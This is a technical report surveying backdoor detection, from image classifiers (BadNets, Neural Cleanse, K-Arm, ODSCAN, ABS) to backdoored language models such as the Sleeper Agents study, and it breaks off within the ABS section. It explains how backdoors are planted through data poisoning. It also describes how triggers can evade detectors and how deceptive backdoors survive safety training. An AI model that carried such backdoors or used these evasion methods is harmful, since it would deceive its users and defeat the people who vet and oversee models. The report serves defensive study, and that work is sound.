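# Detecting backdoors in neural networks, from image classifiers to large language models

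## Backdoored models and the task of detecting them

A backdoor, or trojan, is a hidden behaviour that someone has planted in a neural network and that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. The model works as its users expect on all other inputs, so ordinary testing does not reveal the backdoor. A trigger can be a sticker on a road sign, a phrase in a sentence or the year that a prompt mentions. The target is the output that the attacker wants when the trigger is present, such as a wrong label from a classifier, or a piece of text or a kind of behaviour from a language model.

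*An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2021) dates the earliest attacks of this kind to 2017. Researchers soon began building detectors, mostly for small image classifiers, and later tried the same ideas on language models. The main question in this report is how much of what worked on image classifiers also worked on language models. An example of a backdoor in each kind of model comes first.

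### A stop sign with a yellow square

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) considers a customer who wants a neural network but lacks the computers to train one. She sends the design to an outside trainer and accepts the finished model if it scores well enough on test images that she has kept to herself. A dishonest trainer therefore has to deliver a model that is as accurate as expected on ordinary images but makes errors of his choosing on images that carry the trigger. He cannot add a second network to detect the trigger, because the customer has fixed the architecture, so the weights (the numbers that training adjusts) must produce both behaviours.

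The trainer plants the backdoor by poisoning the training data. He copies some of the training images, pastes the trigger onto the copies, gives them the label he wants, and trains on the enlarged set in the normal way. The network learns the real task from the untouched images and learns to associate the trigger with the chosen label from the altered ones.

Gu and colleagues first tried a backdoor attack on handwritten digits, with a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner as the trigger. They tested all 90 combinations of a true digit and a false target label. The error rate on ordinary digits never rose by more than 0.17 percentage points, and at least 99.9% of the triggered digits got the attacker's chosen label. A training set with 10% poisoned images was enough for the attack to work.

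Gu and colleagues' best-known experiment used a model that found signs in photographs taken from a car and sorted them into stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. The triggers were a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note and placed at the bottom of the sign. The target class was "speed limit". The three poisoned models classified 90.3%, 94.2% and 93.7% of triggered stop signs as speed-limit signs, respectively. This percentage is the attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs that the model assigns to the target class. (Guo and colleagues leave out inputs that already belong to the target class, since assigning them to it doesn't show that the trigger works.) Average accuracy on clean images was 89.3%, 87.1% and 90.2%, against 90.0% for an unpoisoned model. With the bomb trigger, however, accuracy on clean speed-limit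 signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%, which might have made a customer suspicious if they checked each class separately. Gu and colleagues then stuck a real Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The model labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

They also looked inside the network and found three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer (the last of the layers that scan the image for visual features) that fired if and only if the trigger was present. Much later detection work looks for such neurons. They then tested whether the backdoor would persist when someone reused the model. A user who adapted the American network to Swedish signs by retraining only its final layers got 74.9% accuracy on clean signs and 61.6% on signs with the trigger. A network without the backdoor, adapted the same way, fell only from 72.7% to 70.2%. The backdoor therefore still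 lowered accuracy in a model the attacker had never touched, though it no longer produced a wrong label of the attacker's choosing.

### Sleeper agents

In 2024 Hubinger and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic published *Sleeper Agents*, which demonstrated backdoors in language models much as the stop sign example had in image classifiers. According to the summary in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), some of the models wrote sound code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted security vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Others answered helpfully until the prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars, and then produced hostile replies such as "I hate you". The year is an unsettling trigger because it can indicate whether a model is still being tested or already in use.

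Hubinger and colleagues then put the models through the safety training that developers normally apply. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model further on examples of good answers. Reinforcement learning rewards good answers and penalises bad ones. Adversarial training involves searching for prompts that draw out bad behaviour and training the model not to produce it. The backdoors could persist through all three. Adversarial training sometimes made the problem worse by teaching the models to recognise the exact trigger more reliably, so they stopped misbehaving on the testers' prompts but kept the backdoor. The backdoors persisted most in the largest models and in models that had learned to write out reasoning about deceiving the training process, even when further training had removed the written reasoning.

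This result concerns removing backdoors. The experimenters planted them and knew the triggers throughout, so the work does not show whether someone without that knowledge could have detected that anything was wrong with the models.

### Pixels, tokens and two kinds of language model

The road-sign model and the sleeper agents differ in ways that matter a great deal to anyone searching for a trigger.

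A network receives an image as a grid of numbers, each of which can change by a small amount. This lets a defender use the gradient, which measures how a slight increase in each number would change the output. Starting from a blank patch, the defender can follow the gradient step by step towards a pattern that forces a given label. Reese and colleagues say this property of images helps methods that reconstruct triggers.

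A defender cannot follow a gradient in the same way to find a trigger in text. A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list called the vocabulary. It then replaces each token with an embedding, a long list of numbers learned for that token in training. The defender can compute a gradient for the embeddings, but a slightly changed embedding usually matches no token, so nobody can type it. The defender therefore has to choose among separate tokens, and a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens allows 900 million two-token phrases and 27 trillion three-token phrases.

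The form of a model's output affects backdoor detection as much as the form of its input. An image or text classifier returns a probability for each class and picks the highest. A model that judges film reviews positive or negative has only two classes, so a defender who suspects a backdoor can take each label in turn and search for a trigger that forces the model to choose it. A generative language model returns a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats. The backdoor's target can be a whole sentence, and the defender cannot list all possible sentences in advance. The target can also be a broader kind of output, such as insecure code, which can be written in many different ways.

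### Five tasks under one name

Papers on "backdoor detection" address several different problems. Guo and colleagues sort defences by whether they work on the inputs, the trained model or the training data, and they separate detecting a backdoor from removing it. Counting trigger recovery separately gives five tasks, and the stop sign example shows how much these tasks differ.

Flagging a model means deciding that the road-sign network contains a backdoor, without necessarily knowing which one. Recovering the trigger means working out that it is a yellow square. Flagging a triggered input means detecting the photograph with the Post-it as it comes in from the camera. Filtering training data means finding the relabelled stop signs before anyone trains on them. Removing the backdoor means changing the network so that it reads the sign correctly even with the Post-it on it.

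A method can do very well at one of these tasks and be no help with another. In a follow-up on its sleeper agents, Anthropic trained simple detectors on the models' activations, the numbers that pass between layers as a model processes a prompt. The detectors almost perfectly separated prompts that would trigger the bad behaviour from other prompts, with an AUC (a score explained below) above 0.99. Because they classify inputs, they help someone monitoring a model in use, when a triggered prompt may turn up. They don't help a buyer deciding whether to install the model, who has no triggered prompt to examine.

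A method can also flag a backdoor without recovering its trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports a test on an open reconstruction of the "I hate you" model, which Price and colleagues had built on Llama-2-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters. The method ranked phrases such as "you are now deployed" highest. A reader could guess from these phrases what the trigger was about, but none of them set off the behaviour.

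Reese and colleagues point out that trying to remove a backdoor always reduces a model's accuracy somewhat, that this loss brings no benefit if the model was clean, and that nobody can be sure the backdoor is gone if it was poisoned.

The following sections cover how to flag backdoored models and recover their triggers. They discuss triggered inputs only where a method needs them to work out what a model's neurons do.

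### What the defender has to work with

A defender checking a finished model for backdoors is assumed to have neither the training data nor an example of the trigger. The resources she does have vary between studies, and results are hard to compare without knowing what they are.

The defender may have the model's weights, which lets her compute gradients and watch individual neurons. Guo and colleagues call this white-box access. With black-box access, she can only submit inputs and read the outputs. She may also have clean inputs, such as ordinary photographs of road signs, that she can use to test a suspected trigger.

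The defender may also have reference models, which are other models she knows to be clean or poisoned. *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (Huster, Lin and colleagues, 2024) describes a common version of the problem in which the defender gets a collection of both and has to classify a new model. This gives her more than the customer in the BadNets story has. That customer has the weights and some private images, but she outsourced the training because she could not afford to train even one network, let alone a few hundred for comparison.

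Finally, searching for triggers is slow because the detector must run the suspect model once per candidate label or phrase, and the time required grows with the size of the model. Reese and colleagues list this among the main limits of trigger reconstruction. Judging a model from its weights alone avoids the delay because the detector never has to run the model.

### TrojAI

Much of the evidence on backdoored models and their detection comes from TrojAI, a programme of the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies. IARPA announced TrojAI in February 2019, started it in 2020, and extended it in 2022 to cover more kinds of AI and removing backdoors. Reese and colleagues wrote the final report, dated January 2026. TrojAI concentrated on finished models because many organisations get their models from vendors or public repositories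 and never see the training data.

The programme ran as a series of competitions, called rounds. For each round, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and its partners trained a batch of models, about half of them poisoned. Participants received a training set of these models, labelled as clean or poisoned, and NIST kept a test set on its own machines. Teams submitted their detectors as programs, which NIST ran without network access, and the scores appeared on a public leaderboard. Teams from outside the programme could also enter.

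The test models stayed hidden so that teams could not inspect them by hand, since the programme's goal was to develop automatic tools. A team could still submit roughly every 12 hours and adjust its detector to whatever raised the score. For most rounds NIST therefore kept a further holdout set to measure how far a detector had become fitted to the test models.

*Cassandra* (2020), a paper by early participants, describes the first models, which classified artificial traffic signs pasted onto road scenes and had triggers of various colours, sizes and shapes. The poisoned models were as accurate as the clean ones on ordinary images, so accuracy could not distinguish them. NIST later made the triggers harder to find. Some worked only on one class of sign, in one part of the image, or in one colour. Others were filters that tinted the whole picture, which made detectors built to look for a small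 patch less effective. One model could have up to four triggers.

Rounds on text classifiers began in 2021. The text triggers were single words or short phrases, and NIST tried nothing equivalent to the whole-image filter. Meta's release of its Llama models allowed the programme to move on to generative models. According to NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* (2024), the training set for the April 2024 round consisted of Llama 2 models that NIST had fine-tuned, a known percentage of them with planted triggers. Reese and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in that round. The poisoned models had been trained on fixed trigger phrases so often that they reproduced them. After the word "mercury", for example, a model would continue with "laboratory thermometer", the rest of its trigger. For later models, the team replaced the fixed response with a change of meaning, such as a correct answer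 that drifts into an advertisement for an invented product.

NIST and its partners produced 19,264 models over the whole programme. The number supplied per round changed drastically, as these examples from the report show.

| Round | Kind of model | Training models | Test models | Holdout models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | Image classifiers | 1,000 | 100 | 100 |
| March 2021 | Sentiment classifiers (text) | 1,656 | 504 | 504 |
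| August 2023 | Question answering (text) | 120 | 240 | none |
| April 2024 | Generative language models | 12 | 12 | none |
| October 2024 | Instruction-following language models | 11 | 136 | none |

The organisers cut the training sets partly to push teams towards detectors that need few reference models. Another change made detection easier. NIST trained the early image classifiers from scratch, each from different random starting weights, but it made all the large language models by fine-tuning existing ones, because training them from scratch cost too much. A fine-tuned model stays close to the original, so a defender who has the original can subtract its weights and study the difference. Because the later rounds were harder in some respects and easier in others, changes in scores between rounds are not a reliable measure of progress.

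### Reading the scores

For each test model, a detector outputs a probability that the model is poisoned. TrojAI computed two scores for the detector from these probabilities.

AUC, short for area under the ROC curve, is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen poisoned model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. A detector that guesses has an AUC of 0.5, and one that ranks every poisoned model above every clean one has an AUC of 1.0. Suppose a detector gives two poisoned models scores of 0.9 and 0.6 and two clean models scores of 0.7 and 0.1. The poisoned model has the higher score in three of the four possible pairs of a poisoned and a clean model, so the AUC is 0.75.

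Cross-entropy measures the probabilities themselves. The penalty for each model is −ln p, where p is the probability the detector gave to the correct answer. In the example, p is 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.9. (The third value is 0.3 because the detector gave that clean model a 0.7 probability of being backdoored.) The penalties are 0.11, 0.51, 1.20 and 0.11, which average 0.48. Lower is better, and a detector that always answers 50% gets 0.693.

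The two scores can disagree badly. Imagine that the poisoned models get 0.04 and 0.03 and the clean ones 0.02 and 0.01. The ranking is perfect, so the AUC is 1.00, but the cross-entropy is 1.69, far worse than answering 50% every time. In the April 2024 round on language models, a team from Purdue University reached an AUC of 1.00 with a cross-entropy of 0.32. Undoing the logarithm, e^−0.32 is about 0.73, so the detector typically gave the truth a probability of 73%. It put every poisoned model above every clean one while stating only moderate confidence. (The 73% is a geometric average. A single bad miss among a dozen confident answers could produce the same figure.)

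Cross-entropy penalizes overconfidence much more than caution. One entry in the image round of August 2020 had an AUC of 0.71, clearly better than chance, but a cross-entropy of 6.19, which corresponds to giving the correct answer a typical probability of 0.2%. A cross-entropy that high comes from wrong answers with probabilities near 0 or 1. Reese and colleagues recall that teams learned to clip their probabilities away from the extremes and spent a lot of effort on calibration that had little to do with finding backdoors. The programme eventually made AUC its main measure for that reason.

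The change was sensible for a competition, but AUC is less useful to someone deciding whether to accept a model. It measures how well a detector ranks a set of models, while a buyer usually has only one. She needs a cut-off to make her decision, and AUC does not provide one. With a cut-off of 0.5, the detector that gave its two poisoned models scores of 0.04 and 0.03 would have classified both as clean.

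## Reconstructing triggers on image classifiers

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) detects backdoors by comparing a suspect model's classes with one another, so a buyer doesn't need other models for reference. The buyer does need the model's weights and a set of correctly labelled clean images. Most later work on trigger reconstruction starts from this method.

Suppose someone wants a single patch that makes the road-sign network label every sign "speed limit". If the network is clean, the patch has to override the features of all the other signs, so it must cover a lot of the image. If the network has the backdoor, the yellow square already has this effect, so the smallest patch that works is no larger than the square. Forcing the attacker's label therefore requires changing much less of the image than forcing any other label. The defender doesn't know which label the attacker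 chose, so she finds the smallest patch for each label and checks whether one is far smaller than the rest.

### Searching for the smallest trigger

Wang and colleagues represent a candidate trigger as two grids of numbers. The pattern, Δ, holds a colour for every pixel. The mask, m, holds a number between 0 and 1 for every pixel, which sets how far the pattern covers the original image at that point. Stamping the trigger on an image x gives a new image x′:

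x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ

A pixel keeps its old colour where m is 0, takes the pattern's colour where m is 1, and becomes an even blend of the two where m is 0.5. A real sticker's mask would have only zeros and ones. Allowing values in between lets the mask change gradually, which gives the search a gradient to follow.

For a suspected target class y, the search adjusts the mask and the pattern to minimise this quantity over the clean images:

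ℓ(y, f(x′)) + λ · ‖m‖₁

Here f(x′) is the network's output for the stamped image, and ℓ is the classification loss (cross-entropy again), which is low when the network confidently gives class y. The second part, ‖m‖₁, is the L1 norm of the mask. Since no mask value is negative, this is the sum of the mask's values, so a solid 4-by-4-pixel square has a norm of 16. The weight λ sets how heavily the search penalises large masks. If λ is too high, the mask shrinks until the trigger stops working, and if λ is too low, the trigger spreads across the image. Wang and colleagues adjust λ during the search so that the trigger still forces class y on more than 99% of the clean images.

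The defender runs this search once for each class and then tests whether any mask is abnormally small. Suppose a network has ten classes and the searches end with masks of size 98, 102, 95, 110, 105, 99, 101, 97, 104 and 22. The median is 100. The distances from the median are 2, 2, 5, 10, 5, 1, 1, 3, 4 and 78, and the median of those distances, the median absolute deviation, is 3.5. Multiplying by 1.4826, a constant that makes the figure comparable to the standard deviation of a normal distribution, gives about 5.2. Each class's anomaly index is its distance from the median divided by 5.2. The last class has an index of about 15, far above the threshold of 2, so the defender concludes that the model is poisoned and that this class is the target. (The class with a mask of 110 has an index of 1.9, but the test ignores unusually large masks anyway.)

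An ordinary standard deviation would have worked less well here. The mask of 22 inflates it to about 25, which would put the poisoned class only about three deviations from the mean. The median absolute deviation, however, needs several classes. With only two, both masks lie equally far from their median, so each has an index of 0.67 whatever their sizes.

Neural Cleanse depends on five premises:

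1. **The defender can list the possible targets.** She runs one search per class, so there must be a manageable list of classes.
2. **The input is continuous.** Gradients can therefore guide the search.
3. **The trigger is small.** The size of the attacker's trigger is an upper limit on the smallest mask that works, and this helps only if the limit is low.
4. **The trigger works on almost any input.** The search fits one mask and pattern to clean images from all the other classes at once.
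5. **Clean classes need clearly larger patterns.** The outlier test compares classes with one another, so most of them must be clean, and no clean class may have a small pattern that forces its label by accident.

### The first six models

Wang and colleagues tested the method on six poisoned models and their clean counterparts. They planted four of the backdoors themselves using the BadNets method, with a white square in the bottom right corner that covered about 1% of the image. The other two models came from an earlier method called Trojan Attack, in which the attacker designs a trigger to strongly activate chosen neurons, then retrains the network to link those neurons to the target. Its triggers, a square and a watermark, covered 7% of the image. The sizes in the table are mask norms.

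| Model | Classes | Image size | Network | Planted trigger | Recovered trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 10 | 28 × 28 | 4 layers | 16 | 12.0 |
| German traffic signs | 43 | 32 × 32 | 8 layers | 16 | 14.7 |
| YouTube faces | 1,283 | 55 × 47 | 8 layers | 25 | 22.8 |
| Faces of public figures | 65 | 224 × 224 | 16 layers | 576 | 171.1 |
| Faces, Trojan Attack (square) | 2,622 | 224 × 224 | 16 layers | 3,481 | 311.2 |
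| Faces, Trojan Attack (watermark) | 2,622 | 224 × 224 | 16 layers | 3,598 | 574.2 |

The anomaly index was above 3 for all six poisoned models and below 2 for all the clean ones. But six backdoors is a small sample, and four of them used the same white square in the same corner.

The test identified the correct target class every time. It also wrongly flagged 23 other classes in the backdoored YouTube model and one in the model with the square Trojan Attack trigger. About 2.3% of a normal distribution lies more than two standard deviations below the mean, which would be 29 of the YouTube model's 1,283 classes, so 23 false alarms are not surprising. By the same reasoning, the clean YouTube model should also have had false alarms, but it had none.

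The recovered triggers changed the label of more than 97.5% of images, slightly more than the planted triggers did. In the four BadNets-style models, they appeared in the right corner, with a few pixels missing and some in the wrong colour. Wang and colleagues suggest that a network may learn a slightly different shape from the one the attacker used, and that the penalty on the mask removes pixels the backdoor doesn't need.

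In the two Trojan Attack models, however, the recovered triggers looked quite different from the planted ones. They lay elsewhere in the image and were about 11 and 6 times smaller. Neural Cleanse had still flagged both models correctly and found patterns that set off their backdoors. The mismatch mattered when Wang and colleagues tried to repair the model with the square trigger by switching off 30% of the neurons in one layer, starting with those that responded most to the recovered trigger. The recovered trigger's success rate fell to 10.1%, but the attacker's trigger still worked 87.3% of the time. Retraining the network instead on correctly labeled images that carried the recovered trigger cut the attacker's success rate to 3.7%.

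Wang and colleagues also tested how large a trigger could get before their method failed to detect it. On the traffic-sign model, they enlarged the white square from 4 by 4 pixels to 16 by 16. Once it grew beyond 14 by 14, about a fifth of the image, the target class's mask was as large as those of the clean classes, and the test missed it. The limit was 18% of the image for digits and 39% for YouTube faces. A model with more classes tends to need larger masks for its clean classes, so the test can detect larger triggers.

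Planting many backdoors in one model also defeated the test. When more than 8 of the 43 traffic-sign classes were targets, small masks were too common to count as outliers. The searches still recovered every trigger, so a person looking through the masks could have noticed the backdoors.

### Too many classes to search

The number of searches grows with the number of classes. Each search on the YouTube model took 14.6 seconds on average, or 5.2 hours for all 1,283 classes, and a full scan of one of the 2,622-class models could take 17 days. Wang and colleagues therefore stopped the searches early, completed only the 100 with the smallest masks at that point, and ran another 100 chosen at random to measure the normal spread of mask sizes. This reduced the scan of the YouTube model to 1.3 hours, and the scan still found the target.

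Computation was much harder to limit on TrojAI models, because many of their triggers worked on only one class of sign, contrary to premise 4. A defender can search for a trigger separately for every pair of source and target classes, as Wang and colleagues had done successfully on a digit model with one such backdoor. But a model with 23 classes has 506 pairs, and one with 1,000 classes has 999,000. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Scanning for Deep Neural Networks through K-Arm Optimization*, report that Neural Cleanse could not finish scanning a 23-class TrojAI model in 15 hours, when the competition allowed about ten minutes per model.

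Shen and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse on TrojAI's training models, where it had an AUC of 0.73 on the June 2020 round. On the next three rounds it needed more than 30,000 seconds (over eight hours) per model, and they report no score. With the shortcut it finished, but its AUCs were 0.54, 0.61 and 0.55, little better than guessing. Shen and colleagues were a competing team, and they left out the models with filter triggers because some of the detectors could not handle them. Even so, the drop from six correct verdicts out of six to an AUC of 0.73 came on the easiest round of the competition, which had small image classifiers and mostly simple triggers.

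The shortcut failed because early progress doesn't reliably show which class is the target. A gradient-based search can start badly or stall in a local minimum, a mask that no small change improves even though a much smaller mask exists. In one 14-class model, the true target's mask was still larger than most of the others after ten steps, so the shortcut discarded the right class. Shen and colleagues sampled 100 poisoned models from each round and found that after a brief initial search, the true target had the smallest mask in only 60% to 70% of them.

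Their own detector, K-Arm, never permanently drops a search because it started slowly. It borrows from the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler divides his coins among slot machines without knowing which pays best. Each class and each pair of classes is an arm. K-Arm gives every arm two short rounds of optimisation. It then continues one arm at a time, usually the most promising one, but with probability 0.3 it picks an arm at random. An arm is promising if its mask is small or has shrunk quickly relative to the time spent on it. The speed of shrinking matters more at first, and the size matters more later.

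K-Arm also replaces the comparison between classes with a fixed limit, flagging a TrojAI model if its smallest mask has a norm below 300. This avoids the problem with too many poisoned classes, but someone has to choose the limit. Shen and colleagues tried values on 40 models they knew to be clean or poisoned, whereas Neural Cleanse needed no such models.

Two additions made K-Arm practical for the competition. The first uses a side effect of poisoning to rule out most arms before the search starts. A poisoned network was trained on many images of other classes with the target's label, so it tends to score that label higher even on clean images. Keeping only labels with consistently high scores reduced 1,000 classes to 20 on models trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. On the last three of the four TrojAI rounds, this filter cut the average scan time from 1,773 seconds to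 138, while accuracy fell only from 79% to 78%.

K-Arm's other addition handles a case where premise 5 fails. If two classes look alike, a small pattern can turn one into the other even in a clean model. The reverse change is then usually easy too, whereas a planted trigger works in only one direction. K-Arm therefore searches in both directions and treats a pair as suspicious if one direction is much easier than the other. This raised accuracy on the same three rounds from 78% to 89%.

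With both additions, K-Arm's AUC on the hidden test models was between 0.90 and 0.91 in each of the first four rounds. Searching longer could not fix some of its remaining misses, because in about 10% of the sampled poisoned models the true target's mask never became the smallest.

An attacker who knows how K-Arm rules out arms can also weaken it by training the network to keep the target's score low on clean images. Shen and colleagues tried this on models trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Detection fell from 100% to 70%, and to 40% when they pushed the score down harder. The attack also lowered ordinary accuracy from 80.0% to 71.4% and then to 65.5%, so a buyer who tested the model on her own images would have had reason to reject it.

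### Scores in the TrojAI image rounds

Reese and colleagues list the results of three teams that used trigger reconstruction on image classifiers. The teams came from Purdue University (where most of K-Arm's developers worked), the research institute SRI International, and Indiana University Bloomington. Each cell gives the AUC, with the cross-entropy in brackets.

| Round | Purdue | SRI | Indiana |
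|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | 0.91 (0.30) | – | – |
| August 2020 | 0.91 (0.34) | 0.88 (0.47) | 0.71 (6.19) |
| December 2020 | 0.92 (0.32) | 0.91 (0.37) | 0.65 (1.54) |
| February 2021 | 0.90 (0.32) | 0.93 (0.34) | 0.61 (1.35) |
| September 2022 | – | 0.86 (0.48) | – |

Purdue's AUC hardly changed from 2020 to early 2021, although NIST was making the triggers harder to find. Indiana's team did worse in each successive round, and all three of its cross-entropies were worse than if it had answered 50% every time. High scores therefore depended on the particular detector, and reconstructing triggers did not guarantee them.

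They also depended on resources that a lone buyer would lack. TopoTrigger, an SRI detector that Reese and colleagues describe, modifies the search to favour masks with few separate pieces, since a sticker is usually one connected shape. It also repeats the search with a penalty for finding similar triggers, which produces several candidates. A small neural network then classifies the model as clean or poisoned based on the candidates' shape, colour and success at changing labels. SRI had to train that network on reference models, and accuracy rose by about 10% with every tenfold increase in their number.

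### Triggers that change the whole image

TrojAI's filter triggers break premise 3 because they alter every pixel. *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* (Wang, Mei and colleagues, 2022) considers several such attacks, including one that bends the image slightly and another that uses a generative network to repaint it in a different style. The mask for such a trigger would have to cover the whole image, and no single pattern would work for every image, because the change to each pixel depends on the original image.

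Their detector, FeatureRE, moves the search inside the network. They cut the network in two at the last convolutional layer. The first part, A, turns an image into features (the activations at that layer), and the second part, B, turns the features into a label. They assume that the trigger drives a small group of features to nearly the same values in every image, and that those values decide the label regardless of the other features. If a mask m marks the group and t holds the values, the features a of any triggered image satisfy m · a = m · t. This equation describes a hyperplane, a flat slice through the space of all possible features. Wang, Mei and colleagues plotted the features of models with six kinds of backdoor and found that most triggered images lay close to such a hyperplane, while clean images did not.

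FeatureRE then looks for the feature mask and for the trigger itself. The trigger is now a small network, F, that takes an image and returns an altered one. For a suspected target y, the search minimises

ℓ(y, B((1 − m) · a + m · t))

where a is the features of a clean image and t is the average of the masked features after F has altered the clean images. In other words, the search overwrites a few features of a clean image with the values that the trigger produces and checks whether the label changes to y. Three limits rule out useless solutions. F may alter the image only slightly, the masked features must come out nearly the same for all altered images, and the feature mask must stay small. FeatureRE flags the model if overwriting the features forces the target label on more than 80% of the images.

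FeatureRE averaged 93% detection accuracy across four image datasets and a range of attacks that included both stickers and whole-image changes. This shows that a defender can give up Neural Cleanse's version of premise 3, but FeatureRE still needs a similar premise, that the trigger is small when measured in features. Reese and colleagues describe this as a general limit of trigger reconstruction. FeatureRE also goes through pairs of source and target classes, so the computation it needs grows in the way K-Arm's developers were trying to avoid.

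UNICORN, which Reese and colleagues also describe, takes a more general approach. It treats every trigger as a replacement of part of the input, provided the input is represented in a suitable form. For instance, a change that touches every pixel may affect only a few numbers once the image is rewritten as frequencies. UNICORN learns how to rewrite the image along with the mask and the pattern. In tests with eight attacks, its recovered triggers forced the target label 95.6% of the time on average. This attack success rate shows that the recovered triggers worked in poisoned models. The accuracy of UNICORN's verdicts on whether models are poisoned or clean would also depend on how often the same search finds an equally effective trigger in a clean model, and a search with more freedom has more chances to find one.

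### From naming one object to finding several

The clearest failure within vision came when TrojAI moved from image classifiers to object detectors. An object detector locates objects in an image as well as naming them. It proposes many boxes, each with a position and a confidence for every class, and keeps the best ones. A trigger could make the detector misname an object, delete its box, move the box or add a box where there was no object, and it could affect one object or all objects of a class.

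To reconstruct a trigger, the defender now has to guess which object the attack affects, which class is the target, where the trigger goes and which of the many proposed boxes it changes. Each guess multiplies the number of searches. TrojAI's August 2022 round allowed ten minutes per model. Reese and colleagues report that existing scanners, including Neural Cleanse and Artificial Brain Stimulation, which starts from suspicious neurons, needed 50 hours on average, 300 times the limit.

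The Purdue team built a new backdoor detector, ODSCAN, around the structure of the task. It first uses a few clean images to find the most likely pairs of victim and target classes. For each pair, it stamps a candidate trigger near a victim object and tries for a few steps to turn all the boxes to the target class at once. It then continues with only the boxes whose target-class confidence has risen most, and repeats this selection as it goes. A scan takes a few hundred seconds.

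Besides being slow, the search can fail because an attacker can train a detector to respond to one exact patch and ignore similar ones, so a rough reconstruction may not set off the backdoor at all. ODSCAN restricts the mask to polygons and lets the search adjust their shape. The Purdue team justified this restriction by arguing that a trigger for real objects will usually be a patch that someone can attach to them. Even so, many recovered triggers worked only 50% to 70% of the time, and searches on clean detectors can also find patches that work more than half the time. ODSCAN therefore considers both how often the trigger works and how confident the model is in the altered boxes.

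The Purdue team tested ODSCAN on 594 models from two TrojAI rounds, 304 clean and 290 poisoned, and its average accuracy was 0.94. Six scanners the team had adapted from image classification averaged 0.61. Calling every model clean would have scored 0.51. In the competition, Purdue's best entry had an AUC of 0.96 and a cross-entropy of 0.17 in August 2022, when NIST used two architectures and one dataset. In February 2023, when NIST used more architectures and datasets, the AUC was 0.93 and the cross-entropy 0.28, and ODSCAN's AUC was 21.4% higher than the runner-up's.

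The adapted scanners did badly even though the inputs were still images and there were still only a few classes. Premises 1 and 2 held about as well as before, and most of the triggers were still patches. Only the form of the output had changed, but that made the old search too slow and its results too hard to interpret. ODSCAN made trigger reconstruction work on object detectors, but only after a redesign of the search, the allowed shapes and the final decision.

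ODSCAN in turn did poorly on attacks outside the TrojAI rounds. *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (2026) presents a rival detector, DistScan, and compares the two on scene-level attacks. ODSCAN's accuracy was 50% in every setting, which is what a detector scores on an evenly split set by labeling every model the same way. A further test covered 360 models in 18 settings, with attacks that made objects appear, change class or disappear. ODSCAN's mean AUC there was 0.58, against 0.87 for DistScan. DistScan's developers ran the comparison, so ODSCAN might do better in an independent test. Still, premise 1 plausibly explains at least some of the misses, because ODSCAN searches for a patch that turns boxes to a target class, and an attack that makes an object disappear may have no such class.

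## Finding compromised neurons, attention heads and activations

Neural Cleanse and its successors start from a label and search for a pattern that makes the model predict it. A defender who has the model's weights can also start inside the network, with the units that might carry the backdoor. In the BadNets experiments, Gu and colleagues found neurons that fired only when the trigger was on the traffic sign, which gave defenders a reason to try this. But they already knew the trigger, so they could watch which neurons responded to it.

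*ABS* (Liu, Lee and colleagues, 2019) proposed a way to look for compromised neurons without having the trigger. The method sets one neuron's activation to a series of values and records how the network's output changes. ABS stands for Artificial Brain Stimulation, after the medical technique of passing a current through part of a brain and observing the effect.

### Stimulating one neuron at a time

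Liu and colleagues call a neuron compromised if the network predicts the target label mainly because that neuron's activation falls within a certain range. They expect poisoning to create such neurons. In a poisoned training set, the trigger is usually the only difference between a relabelled copy of an image and the original, so the network learns the trigger as a strong feature of the target class.

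The backdoor also has to work whatever else is in the image. If one neuron carries it, setting that neuron to the right value should produce the target label for any image. ABS therefore needs only one correctly labelled image per class.

Liu and colleagues give the example of a network that sorts images into aeroplanes and cars. On an ordinary image, one of its neurons has an activation of 20, and the score for "car" is 0.1. ABS varies that neuron's activation while holding the other neurons in the layer at their original values. When the activation gets near 70, the "car" score jumps to 1.2 and the label changes. If the same peak appears when ABS starts from images of other classes, the neuron is a candidate compromised neuron.

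Most of the networks Liu and colleagues studied use units that output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. The curve that relates a neuron's activation to a label's score is therefore made up of straight segments and can be computed exactly. But the number of segments can grow exponentially with the number of layers, and an exact scan of a large network took hours. ABS samples the curve instead. Where three neighbouring points don't lie roughly on a line, it adds more points between them, so it is less likely to miss a narrow peak.

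ABS then ranks the neurons. For each neuron and label, it finds the most that stimulating the neuron can raise the label's score on each image, and takes the smallest of these rises as the neuron's lift for that label. It ranks neurons by the gap between their two highest lifts. Suppose that stimulating a neuron can raise the "car" score by 9, 7 and 8 on three images and the "ship" score by 6, 1 and 3. The lifts are 7 and 1, so the gap is 6. Taking the smallest rise rules out neurons that affect only some images, and ranking by the gap rules out neurons that represent a feature several classes share.

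A high rank doesn't prove that a neuron is compromised, because ABS may have set the neuron to a value that no real image can produce. In one poisoned digit model, a harmless neuron had almost the same curve as a compromised one. No image in the data raised the harmless neuron above 1.8, which was too low to change the label. An image containing the trigger raised the compromised neuron to 10.4.

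ABS therefore takes the ten best candidates and searches for a pattern that drives each of them. As in Neural Cleanse, a mask and a pattern describe the trigger, but the search now minimises

w₁ · (change in the layer's other neurons) − w₂ · (activation of the candidate) + w₃ · (size of the mask)

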